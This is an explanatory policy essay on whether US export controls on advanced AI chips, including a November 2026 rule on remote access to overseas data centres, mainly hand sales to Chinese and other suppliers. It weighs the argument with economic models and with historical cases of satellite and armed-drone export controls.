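# Do AI export controls leave a gap that less capable or less regulated foreign suppliers fill?

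## The argument and the export controls it is about

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before anyone may send an item, or make it available, to certain foreign buyers. The United States applies such rules to the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models. In November 2026, a new rule affected Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot cannot lawfully buy the most advanced chips of the American firm Nvidia, so it rents time on them in data centres outside China, and those data centres may now need an American licence to keep serving it. The company has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

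Backfill occurs when another seller supplies a buyer cut off by an export control. Critics of the controls make the backfill argument, which holds that controls mainly hand sales and influence to other suppliers, above all Chinese ones, and so add little or no security. Congress acknowledged a version of this concern in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of these rules. The Act's statement of policy says that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources.

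### What governments control, and why

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most American export controls on AI. In the preamble to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS justifies the controls on the grounds that a country with enough computing power can train and run models that help it develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, or that support cyber-espionage, sabotage and disinformation. Chips are convenient to control because they are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make good ones.

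Training builds a model from data, and for a leading model it takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, and an operator can spread that work over smaller groups of weaker chips. A chip that is a poor substitute in training may therefore be adequate for inference.

Models are harder to control than chips. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can quickly cut off a customer, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the American developer Anthropic withdraw two of its models. But anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it, so nobody can withdraw access later. AI-enabled systems such as armed drones that pick out their own targets mostly fall under separate State Department rules because they are weapons.

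### The American rules, 2022 to 2026

BIS issued the first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, an American company, filled the earliest gap in the controls with two slightly worse chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data just slowly enough to avoid the licence requirement. A year later, BIS dropped the test of exchange speed in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and those chips then needed a licence too.

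The 2023 tightening also aimed to stop Chinese AI companies from ordering Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates. Many of them began renting chips instead, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The rule seemed to allow this. It banned unlicensed shipments to third countries (countries that are neither the one imposing the control nor its main target) if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS did not specify whether selling computing time counted. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, importing far more than their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

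In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers with different licensing terms for advanced chips, and controlled the weights of certain AI models for the first time. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Industry and several American partners objected, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No replacement came for eighteen months. Meanwhile, in January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened one control by replacing a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. Licences for Nvidia's H200 followed.

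The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. TPP stands for total processing performance, the measure by which BIS ranks chips:

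TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so 12 million corresponds to about 750 H100s, a small installation by industry standards. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from the technology site TechCrunch for both the H100 and the H200. The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

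BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites. An operator who starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese company needs permission at that point, even if the chips arrived years ago for another purpose. Operators already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Systems that only recommend products or content to users are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

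The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those five countries too high. Exports to the United Arab Emirates need licences as well, with an exception for preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and, as National Law Review (2026) notes, its control on model weights.

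Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, and it had backed a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. BIS now maintains that some of these rental arrangements needed a licence all along. Courts may have to settle that, but operators have to decide whether to drop their Chinese customers before any ruling.

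### Five premises

The backfill argument is often stated in one sentence, but getting from a refused sale to a loss of security takes five separate claims. The strong form of the argument, that controls add nothing, requires all five.

1. *The buyer still wants the product after the denial.* Some buyers give up, or make do with less. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, warned that new data centres which fail to win American approval for chips may never finish construction, as The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* reports. An abandoned building buys nothing from anybody. Other buyers find another way to the same American chips, by smuggling or by renting somewhere else. Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe is of this kind, and it is evasion or avoidance of the control, not backfill.

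2. *Another supplier has a good enough product.* The term for this is foreign availability: the existence of a comparable product from suppliers outside the controlling country's reach. What counts as good enough depends on the job. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told reporters that few Chinese firms building AI applications train their own models, and that those which do can manage without very high-end computing. Moonshot and its peers are in a different position. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, speaking to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain the long training runs that leading models require.

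3. *That supplier can deliver enough of it.* A comparable chip that exists in small numbers replaces very little. The useful quantity is the replacement rate, the share of withheld supply that other sellers make up, adjusted for quality. Suppose a control withholds 1,000 chips and a rival sells the same buyers 600 chips, each half as good. The replacement rate is 600 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 30 per cent. Triolo judges that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and one of the sources on Moonshot said that capacity inside China could not make up for what the company would lose abroad.

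4. *The buyer would not have switched anyway.* A Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips because Beijing wants it to, or because it fears the next American rule, would perhaps have moved without this one. Some Chinese companies were already using domestic chips before November 2026. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expects the new restrictions to act as "an accelerator" of that move, which credits them with the speed of the change and leaves its direction to other causes. This premise is the hardest to test, since nobody can observe the world in which the rule was not written.

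5. *The result is worse for security.* Suppose a buyer does switch, completely. It may still end up with slower chips, higher costs and later models, which is what the control was for. Moonshot's sources think its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027. The critic therefore has to show some further harm that outweighs the delay, usually that the lost sales build up a competitor or cost Washington a lever it could have pulled later.

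Much of the disagreement about that last premise is over the time horizon. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026), called the loss of remote access a severe short-term bottleneck for Chinese technology companies and "a massive long-term catalyst for decoupling". Investors seem to have expected something similar. When markets reacted to the rule, Alibaba's shares fell 5 per cent while those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 7 per cent. These price moves reflect investors' expectations and don't show that SMIC can make the chips.

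### Who argues what, and what they stand to gain

The best-known advocate of the backfill argument is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive. He spoke at a closed meeting with members of Congress on 1 December 2026, and his remarks were published as *‘I take full responsibility’*. Huang argued that restrictions on American suppliers can give companies such as Huawei "a protected home market" in which to build scale, develop rival standards and extend Chinese influence abroad. He compared the danger to the loss of leadership in 5G telecommunications. He also said that national security must set the boundaries on sales, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

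That claim is narrower than the one he used to make. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia expands export controls ahead of Huang's Congress hearing* describes years of lobbying for light regulation and treats the company's new stance as a major shift. Nvidia now leaves it to Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern", and in what quantities, and it supports legislation to give the remote-access rule a firm basis in statute. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony for a Senate hearing on 3 December, keeps the principle that the world's AI should run on American technology and does not mention Huawei.

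Policy researchers without Nvidia's commercial stake have made the same argument. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in January 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would push other countries to look for chips outside the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, contends that lost sales have helped Huawei and deprived American firms of revenue that pays for research. But Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told VOA that limits on remote access would have a major impact on the large training runs behind Chinese flagship models. That would be unlikely if Chinese developers could easily switch to other suppliers.

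On the other side, Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei lags too far behind Nvidia in both the quality and the number of chips it can make to replace those the controls withhold. He therefore denies the second and third of the five premises. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council in 2025, has also opposed selling advanced chips to China. Such defenders of the controls can accept that Huawei gains customers, because they think those customers get less computing power than they would have had otherwise.

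Companies on both sides of the debate have money at stake. Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in its financial year to January 2025, roughly 13 per cent of its total, and by May 2026 Huang was saying that the company's forecast included no sales there. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026) gives his explanation in its title. If that were true, Moonshot would hardly need to rent Nvidia chips abroad. On the other side, Micron, an American maker of memory chips that competes with fast-growing Chinese producers, has reportedly lobbied for tighter controls, and Anthropic, which supports strict limits on chips, competes with Moonshot and other Chinese model developers.

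### Two questions in one debate

Huang moves within a sentence from Huawei's home market to Chinese influence around the world, but these are separate matters. An export control can succeed in denying a rival, here China, capability it would otherwise have and still do badly at keeping third countries using American technology.

The evidence needed also differs between China and other countries. To replace withheld chips inside China, Huawei has to make enough for its own country. To win over Malaysia or Brazil, it also has to have chips left to export and offer them on terms that foreign buyers prefer. When a Chinese laboratory switches supplier, Washington worries about what it can build, but when a Thai data centre switches, the concern is who will service its equipment, set its technical standards and be able to cut it off. That concern leads some governments to want sovereign AI, meaning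 AI capacity that the state controls and no foreign government can switch off. An American licence requirement gives them a reason to want it, as would dependence on a Chinese supplier.

American policy pursues both aims. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for exporting the full range of American AI, from chips to models and standards, to allies who would otherwise turn to rivals, and for denying advanced computing to adversaries. BIS (2026) stated both aims in one sentence of its announcement of the November rule. But the two aims often involve the same data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that about 75 per cent of China's overseas AI computing would be in South-east Asia by the end of 2026, so a rule that covers it also affects Thai and Malaysian companies with no Chinese customers.

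By late November Nvidia had already paused shipments of AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report that The Thaiger summarises. Three of the four governments have responded by turning towards Washington. Malaysia's trade minister told companies that they must follow American regulations if they want to stay in the market, Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access to advanced chips, and Kirida said Thailand would have to talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming."

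## What economic theory predicts when one supplier withdraws

American law has addressed the backfill question since 1977, when Congress told the government to stop controlling products that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless the President decided that national security required the control. Officials answer the question through a foreign availability assessment, which covers whether another supplier has a good enough product and whether it can deliver enough, two of the five premises.

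### The foreign availability test

The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to have a process for judging whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective (U.S. Code, 2021). For emerging technologies, another part of the Code also requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed them, what a control would do to their development in the United States, and whether it would limit their spread.

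Under BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, anyone may file a claim that an item is available from foreign suppliers, with evidence such as sales receipts, catalogues, photographs, or signs that a foreign factory has spare capacity. BIS consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies, and the Secretary of Commerce decides, normally within four months. The foreign item must come from outside American jurisdiction, the country in question must be able to get it in practice, and it must be comparable in function, performance, service life and any other quality relevant to the purpose of the control.

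The foreign supply must also be large enough. For "controlled countries," a group that includes China, that means enough to meet the country's military needs. The quantity could be small, since a few thousand chips might satisfy an army and leave the country's AI companies far short. But BIS defends its chip controls by arguing that large-scale computing in general contributes to military power, and on that reading the quantity is much larger.

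If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the control must end unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months and can be extended by twelve. During that time, the U.S. government must negotiate with the supplier's government to stop the supply. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control.

The foreign availability test has seldom changed a control. *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Two led it to lift controls, on automatic saws for silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three it found that existing rules did not require a licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. The nine took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, partly because Commerce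 was reluctant to publish when the Defense Department disagreed. Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad but had never opposed a finding that it was not. Commerce lifted controls on a few more products by early 1988. Congress had strengthened the test in 1985 to shorten the control list, but GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* found that the list had not become shorter.

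There have been few later cases. In 2008 an advisory committee argued that China was making comparable thermal cameras in sufficient quantity, and BIS opened an assessment, announcing it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The next year BIS removed the licence requirement for lower-performance cameras sold to 36 mostly allied countries, citing "the growing number of foreign suppliers" in the Federal Register (2009), but added new requirements for military uses. Sales to China, where the rival cameras were made, still needed a licence. BIS did not drop another camera requirement for close allies until 2024, when it noted that the products were widely available abroad, including in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024).

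The clearest positive finding concerns plasma etching tools, which cut patterns into silicon wafers. A trade association, SEMI, told BIS in July 2014 that Chinese firms were making comparable tools. BIS officials visited a Chinese producer and a chip factory that used its equipment, and in February 2015 the agency announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the control was no longer effective. It asked the State Department to propose removing the tools from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of about forty countries. Three months later BIS let exporters ship them under a licence exception, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The etching tool assessment is the only one listed on the web page of BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation*, which runs the programme.

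The procedure is also outdated. Its rules still rest on a 1979 statute that the 2018 Act mostly repealed, as notes in the U.S. Code show. Its "controlled countries" still include Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004. It also covers only controls that BIS imposes for "national security" reasons. BIS placed its 2022 controls on AI chips under regional stability, so a chipmaker may have no formal right to an assessment.

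### One country or several

The economics behind the test starts with price. When one country withholds some of what it used to sell, the shortage pushes up the price that the buyer will pay. The higher price draws in more supply from other sellers and also persuades the buyer to make do with less. For a small cut, and products of equal quality, standard supply and demand gives

share replaced = (m × s) ÷ (m × s + d)

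Suppose that sellers outside the control have half the market, and that a 1 per cent price rise increases their supply by 2 per cent and reduces demand by 1 per cent. They then replace 50 per cent of what the control withholds. If most of them join the control, leaving outsiders with 10 per cent of the market, the share replaced falls to 17 per cent.

This is why the 2018 Act describes controls that several countries impose together as the most effective kind. But each ally has a reason to stay out, because a country that does not join can pick up the sales. American chip companies have complained that partners' uneven adoption of similar rules made them less competitive, according to a GAO review summarised by MeriTalk. Washington can partly make up for a lack of agreement with its foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.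 A Taiwanese or Korean factory that depends on such technology is then no longer a supplier outside the controls.

The value of s depends mostly on spare capacity. A rival with idle production lines can respond within months, but one running at full capacity has to build a factory or take chips away from other customers. In the short run, it can sell more to one buyer only by selling less to others. If outside sellers hold half the market but s is only 0.2, the share replaced is 9 per cent.

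Differences in quality affect which buyers switch to another supplier. A weaker chip is a much smaller handicap for a company that only runs models than for a laboratory training a leading one. For the laboratory, two chips of half the quality may be worth less than one good chip. The first buyers to switch are therefore likely to be those whose access mattered least to the purpose of the control.

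### The replacement rate, year by year

The replacement rate, the quality-adjusted share of withheld supply that other sellers make up, can change quickly from year to year. Suppose a control denies a buyer 1,000,000 chips a year, and in the first year a rival ships 300,000 chips with 0.4 of the quality, which replaces 12 per cent. If the rival's output then doubles every year and its relative quality rises by 0.1 a year, the rate rises to 30, 72 and 168 per cent over the next three years. On these figures the control looks useless by the fourth year, and perhaps counterproductive.

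That conclusion counts all of the rival's growth as an effect of the control. Without the control, the rival might still have grown at half the pace, with output rising by 50 per cent and relative quality by 0.05 each year. By the fourth year it would then have been supplying the equivalent of about 557,000 withheld chips, on top of the million that the buyer would still have been importing. The control's effect is only the difference between the two paths.

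| Year | Rival's output | Relative quality | Replacement rate | Part caused by the control | The same, if demand grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 0.4 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 600,000 | 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 1,200,000 | 0.6 | 72% | 38% | 17% |
| 4 | 2,400,000 | 0.7 | 168% | 112% | 33% |

The last column assumes that the buyer would have wanted 50 per cent more American chips each year. The control then withholds nearly 3.4 million chips in the fourth year, and the extra growth it causes in the rival's output replaces a third of them, so the same rival with the same factories now looks like a poor substitute. The quality figures also favour the rival, because its relative quality rises every year, which means that it is improving faster than the market leader.

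Even with constant demand, the timing matters. Over the first three years the buyer goes without the equivalent of about 2.5 million chips, and its fourth-year gain of about 123,000 makes up 5 per cent of that. How much weight the later gain deserves depends on the time horizon, so it cannot be determined from a single year's replacement rate.

### Learning in a protected home market

The control might speed up the rival's growth through learning by doing, the tendency of producers to improve and cut costs with experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time total output doubled. If chips followed the same curve, the hypothetical rival's unit cost would fall to about 42 per cent of its first-year level by the fourth year with the control, and to 51 per cent without it. Most of the learning would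 therefore happen even without the extra orders.

Paul Krugman formalized the argument in *Import Protection as Export Promotion* (1984). In the model, one home firm and one foreign firm compete in several separate markets, and each firm's costs fall as it produces more. When the home government shuts the foreign firm out of the home market, the home firm produces more and its costs fall, while the foreign firm loses volume and its costs rise. The home firm then gains sales in every other market too. An American export control has a similar effect on China's market, except that Washington, rather than Beijing, shuts out the American firm. This is the strongest form of Jensen Huang's argument about Huawei, and it follows if the model's assumptions hold.

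One doubtful assumption is that a lack of customers holds the rival back. Washington also restricts the equipment and technology for making advanced chips. If Huawei cannot get enough good chips made, more orders lead to a waiting list and higher prices, and its costs fall only as fast as its suppliers can expand. Higher prices may still pay for research, so the extra orders have some effect.

It is also doubtful that the market would have stayed open without the American rule. Since December 2025, Chinese chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers critical of the controls. The group presents this requirement as a response to American pressure, but Beijing could equally have adopted it sooner or later anyway, in which case the protected market is partly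 Beijing's own doing. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, though the controls may have led it to impose stricter procurement rules, and sooner.

Buyers also learn, and a laboratory that has rewritten its software for another company's chips and trained its engineers on them has less reason to return to its American supplier if the control ends. Officials who later loosen the rule may therefore find that the supplier has fewer customers to regain.

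### When the seller has no chips to spare

The argument that lost sales reduce American firms' research budgets depends on whether those firms could have sold the same chips to someone else. Suppose a company can make 5 million chips and has orders for 7 million. If the government blocks a buyer who wanted 1 million, the company still has orders for 6 million. It sells everything it makes and loses only the extra amount it could have charged with one more bidder. Customers in the United States or allied countries get chips that would otherwise have gone to the blocked buyer.

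The GAIN AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress, would make companies put American customers first when they seek licences to export advanced chips. It makes most sense if each chip sold to China is one that an American buyer goes without.

But scarcity doesn't weaken the argument about learning, because Huawei gets its protected market whether or not Nvidia is sold out. The reply also holds only while the shortage lasts. If the same company expands output to 8 million chips while its remaining customers want 7 million, it loses the million sales it would have made to the blocked buyer, which may by then be content with another supplier. A company that expects this might build less new capacity.

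### Models of coercion and denial

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model a dominant country, or hegemon, whose firms supply inputs that other countries need. The hegemon can demand concessions by threatening to cut those countries off, and the most it can demand depends on how much worse off they would be with their next best supplier. Some industries in the model become more productive as more customers use them, so integration with the hegemon makes the alternatives worse and its threats stronger.

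Other governments anticipate such threats and can tax or subsidise their own firms in advance to move them towards other suppliers, giving up some gains from trade in return for safety. Each country can make itself better off this way. But when many do it without coordinating, each move away from the dominant country's suppliers makes those suppliers less useful to everyone else, and the world economy breaks up more than is good for the countries in it.

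Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger also find that power rises disproportionately as the hegemon gets close to controlling the whole supply of an input. A textbook demand formula shows why. If a buyer spends a share h of its budget for an input on one supplier and then loses that supplier, the effective cost of the input goes up by a factor of

(1 − h)^(−1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily the products replace one another. With σ at 3, losing a supplier that has 99 per cent of the budget raises the cost tenfold. At 90 per cent the cost rises 3.2 times, and at 50 per cent only 1.4 times. A rival that goes from 1 per cent of the market to 10 per cent therefore removes most of the hegemon's leverage while it is still small. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices, and a shortage of Chinese chips would make the loss larger.

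The coercion model explains why a buyer that is denied supply invests in independence. It supports Huang's concern for American influence in third countries more than it supports the claim that controls add no security. In the model, a successful threat never has to be carried out, so the hegemon keeps its customers. Controls on chips for China carry out the threat, with the aim of slowing China down.

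For denial itself, an older paper by Krugman, *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979), is a useful starting point. An advanced region invents new products at rate i, and each year a fraction t of the products that only it can make spreads to the other region. In the long run the share of products that only the leader can make settles at

i ÷ (i + t)

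Krugman was studying wages and trade, took both rates as given, and did not model export controls. But a control is an attempt to lower t, the rate at which technology spreads. Suppose i, the leader's rate of innovation, is 10 per cent a year and t is 20 per cent, so that a third of all products are made only by the leader. If a control halves t, that share rises to half. If lost revenue also cuts innovation to 8 per cent, the share is 44 per cent, which is still a gain. But if the other region also increases its own efforts enough to bring t back to 20 per cent, the share falls to 29 per cent, below where it started. So a control widens the lead only if it slows the spread of technology by a larger proportion than it slows the leader's innovation.

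### ITIF's simulation of a complete break

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (November 2025) simulates an extreme case in which American chip firms lose all their sales to China. Those firms supplied about half of the $151 billion of chips that China bought in 2024, so they would lose about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF assumes they would keep spending the same share of revenue on research, so their research spending would fall by about $14 billion from $56 billion.

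Most of the lost sales go to firms outside China. South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, largely in memory chips, European Union firms $15.3 billion, Taiwanese firms $14.1 billion and Japanese firms $12.3 billion. Mainland Chinese firms gain $9.1 billion, or about 12 per cent of the total. After five years their share of the world market is 7.5 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent without the break.

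These results depend heavily on how ITIF distributes the losses. For each type of chip, it removes the American firms and scales up other countries' 2022 world market shares until they fill the gap. It therefore assumes that rivals replace the American firms fully from the start, with no capacity shortages, worse products or improvement with practice. It also assumes that American firms cannot sell the chips elsewhere, which would be wrong in a shortage. Chinese firms probably sell far more at home than their share of the world market suggests, so the $9.1 billion assigned to them could be too low. ITIF concludes that controls should be kept "to a minimum", but the simulation estimates only their possible costs, not the value of any security they provide.

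The scenario is also far from current policy, as ITIF acknowledges. American controls cover advanced chips and the technology for making them, while the simulation covers all chips, including the sensors and microcontrollers in cars. In one of ITIF's milder scenarios, which are closer to current policy, American firms lose a quarter of their sales to China. That is $19.2 billion, not much more than Nvidia alone was earning there a year earlier, and mainland Chinese firms gain $2.3 billion of it. However, ITIF leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which limits the AI chips that Taiwanese and Korean firms can sell to China. With those competitors restricted, Chinese firms would probably capture a larger share of the replacement sales, but the total replaced would be smaller.

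## Satellites, armed drones, surveillance systems and telecoms

Theory does not settle how large the backfill effect is, so both sides argue from history. Critics of export controls cite commercial satellites and armed drones, two markets that American firms led until Washington made foreign sales harder. Jensen Huang cites 5G telecoms equipment. Defenders cite solar cells, where Chinese firms took over the market although Washington withheld nothing. Facial recognition is another comparison, since governments already buy it from abroad.

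A precedent is useful only if we know what the government withheld, who supplied a substitute, how good it was, what happened when the government loosened the rule, and what else was going on at the time.

### Commercial satellites

For most of the time since 1976, American law has treated commercial satellites as munitions. Their export was governed by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, which are slower and stricter than the Commerce Department's. Hoffner (2020) traces the changes in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*. In 1996 the government moved satellites to the Commerce Department. The same year, a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built satellite. Two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, allegedly helped the Chinese launch company diagnose that failure and an earlier one, and the government later fined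 them. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles. In 1998 Congress voted to return satellites to the State Department, which licensed their export from 1999 until November 2014.

The rule made licences harder to get for every foreign customer, though it did not ban sales to most countries. A separate law already barred American-built satellites from Chinese rockets unless the President granted a waiver. An operator that wanted to launch from China therefore had good reason to look for a satellite with no American parts.

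European manufacturers offered an alternative to satellites subject to American export controls. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and the first flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Alcatel's share of the market rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, built an ITAR-free satellite for the operator Indosat to launch on a Chinese rocket in 2009. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian component supplier, called licensing delays "unacceptable" and said that the company had reduced its dependence on American parts.

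The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05, according to a 2007 report by the Air Force Research Laboratory, with support from BIS. The companies it surveyed estimated that they lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales to licensing problems between 2003 and 2006, about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales and 1 per cent of its total revenue. An aerospace trade association described a much steeper fall, from 75 per cent of satellite sales in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, according to Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York. Part of the difference may come from comparing single years in a market where a few launches can shift a year's shares considerably.

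Hoffner shows that the American share was already returning to its old level by 2009. In 2013 it reached 69 per cent, higher than ever before, while satellites were still under the State Department's rules. William Reinsch, who had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, was therefore wrong to call this market share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The share might still have been higher without the rules, since a BIS survey covering 2009 to 2012 put the foreign sales lost to export controls at between $988 million and $2 billion.

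The early fall is also hard to interpret because of timing. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, typically three years or more after the order. Much of the 63 per cent share in the late 1990s therefore came from satellites ordered earlier in the decade, when the State Department also controlled them. The low years after 2002 reflect orders from about 1999 onwards, just after the rule tightened and just as the telecoms boom collapsed. That collapse could have reduced the American share as well as total sales, because it bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar, American satellite operators that were likely to buy from American builders. In 2000, Via Satellite acknowledged that it might be impossible to say exactly how much of the decline came from the stricter controls.

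A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the satellites Thales Alenia marketed as ITAR-free, contained American components whose suppliers had failed to get licences. By 2013 the company had dropped its ITAR-free range. When Congress let satellites return to Commerce Department control the following year, it kept the embargo on China, so the reform gives no evidence on whether customers who wanted Chinese launches would return to American builders.

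Congress intended the rule to keep rocket expertise out of China, but neither side's figures measure how much it slowed Chinese rocketry. Hoffner recommends research on that question.

### Armed drones and the missile rules

Drones are a closer precedent, because Washington refused to sell them to friendly governments that then bought from China. The refusals stem from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement announced by the United States and six other countries in 1987, which now has 35 members. Its strictest class, Category I, covers any missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports, even for unarmed drones, and approve them only rarely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

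The thresholds came from nuclear planning. An American weapons laboratory estimated in 1983 that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and officials took 300 km as the shortest useful range in Korea, the most compact theatre they considered. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recounts this history and argues for scrapping much of the regime. Even so, it credits the MTCR with slowing or reversing Scud-type missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. It attributes this success to the clear technological lead of the United States and its allies, and to each member's agreement not to make a sale that another had refused. Suppliers outside the regime had little to offer buyers of ballistic missiles, but they soon had a great deal to offer buyers of drones.

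The United States exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It refused to sell armed drones to the United Arab Emirates, which agreed in 2013 to buy a version of the Predator that could not carry weapons. It refused to sell Jordan even the unarmed version. Iraq tried to buy Predators but did not complete the purchase. All three countries then bought armed drones from China. The UAE bought the Wing Loong, and Iraq and Jordan bought the CH-4B.

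China is outside the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Its best-known drones stayed below the payload limit, at least on paper. The Wing Loong carries 100 kg, the CH-4B 345 kg and the larger Wing Loong II 480 kg, according to the inventories in *United Arab Emirates* and *Jordan*, two country profiles by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. The Wing Loong II is 20 kg short of Category I, much as Nvidia's A800 and H800 fell just short of the first American limit on chips. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China as an exporter of Category I drones.

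Chinese drone sales also carried fewer conditions. Buyers of American drones must use them for their declared purpose, accept monitoring and get Washington's consent before transferring them. The UAE sent Chinese-made Wing Loong drones to Libya, where some appear to have reached the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in breach of an arms embargo. Turkey rushed its own drones to the government Haftar was trying to overthrow and became its main military backer. These transfers are stronger evidence of harm than any market share figure, because the United States had no say in how either side used the drones.

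#### What the buyers got

Reliable numbers are scarce. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, which draws on the arms transfers database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that China delivered 163 strike-capable drones between 2008 and 2018. It also reports that the UAE received 22 per cent of China's 181 drone exports, or about 40 aircraft, while RUSI lists ten armed Chinese drones there. RUSI lists two CH-4Bs in Jordan, but Jordan later advertised six. The Emirati and Chinese officials whom RUSI interviewed were vague about their dealings.

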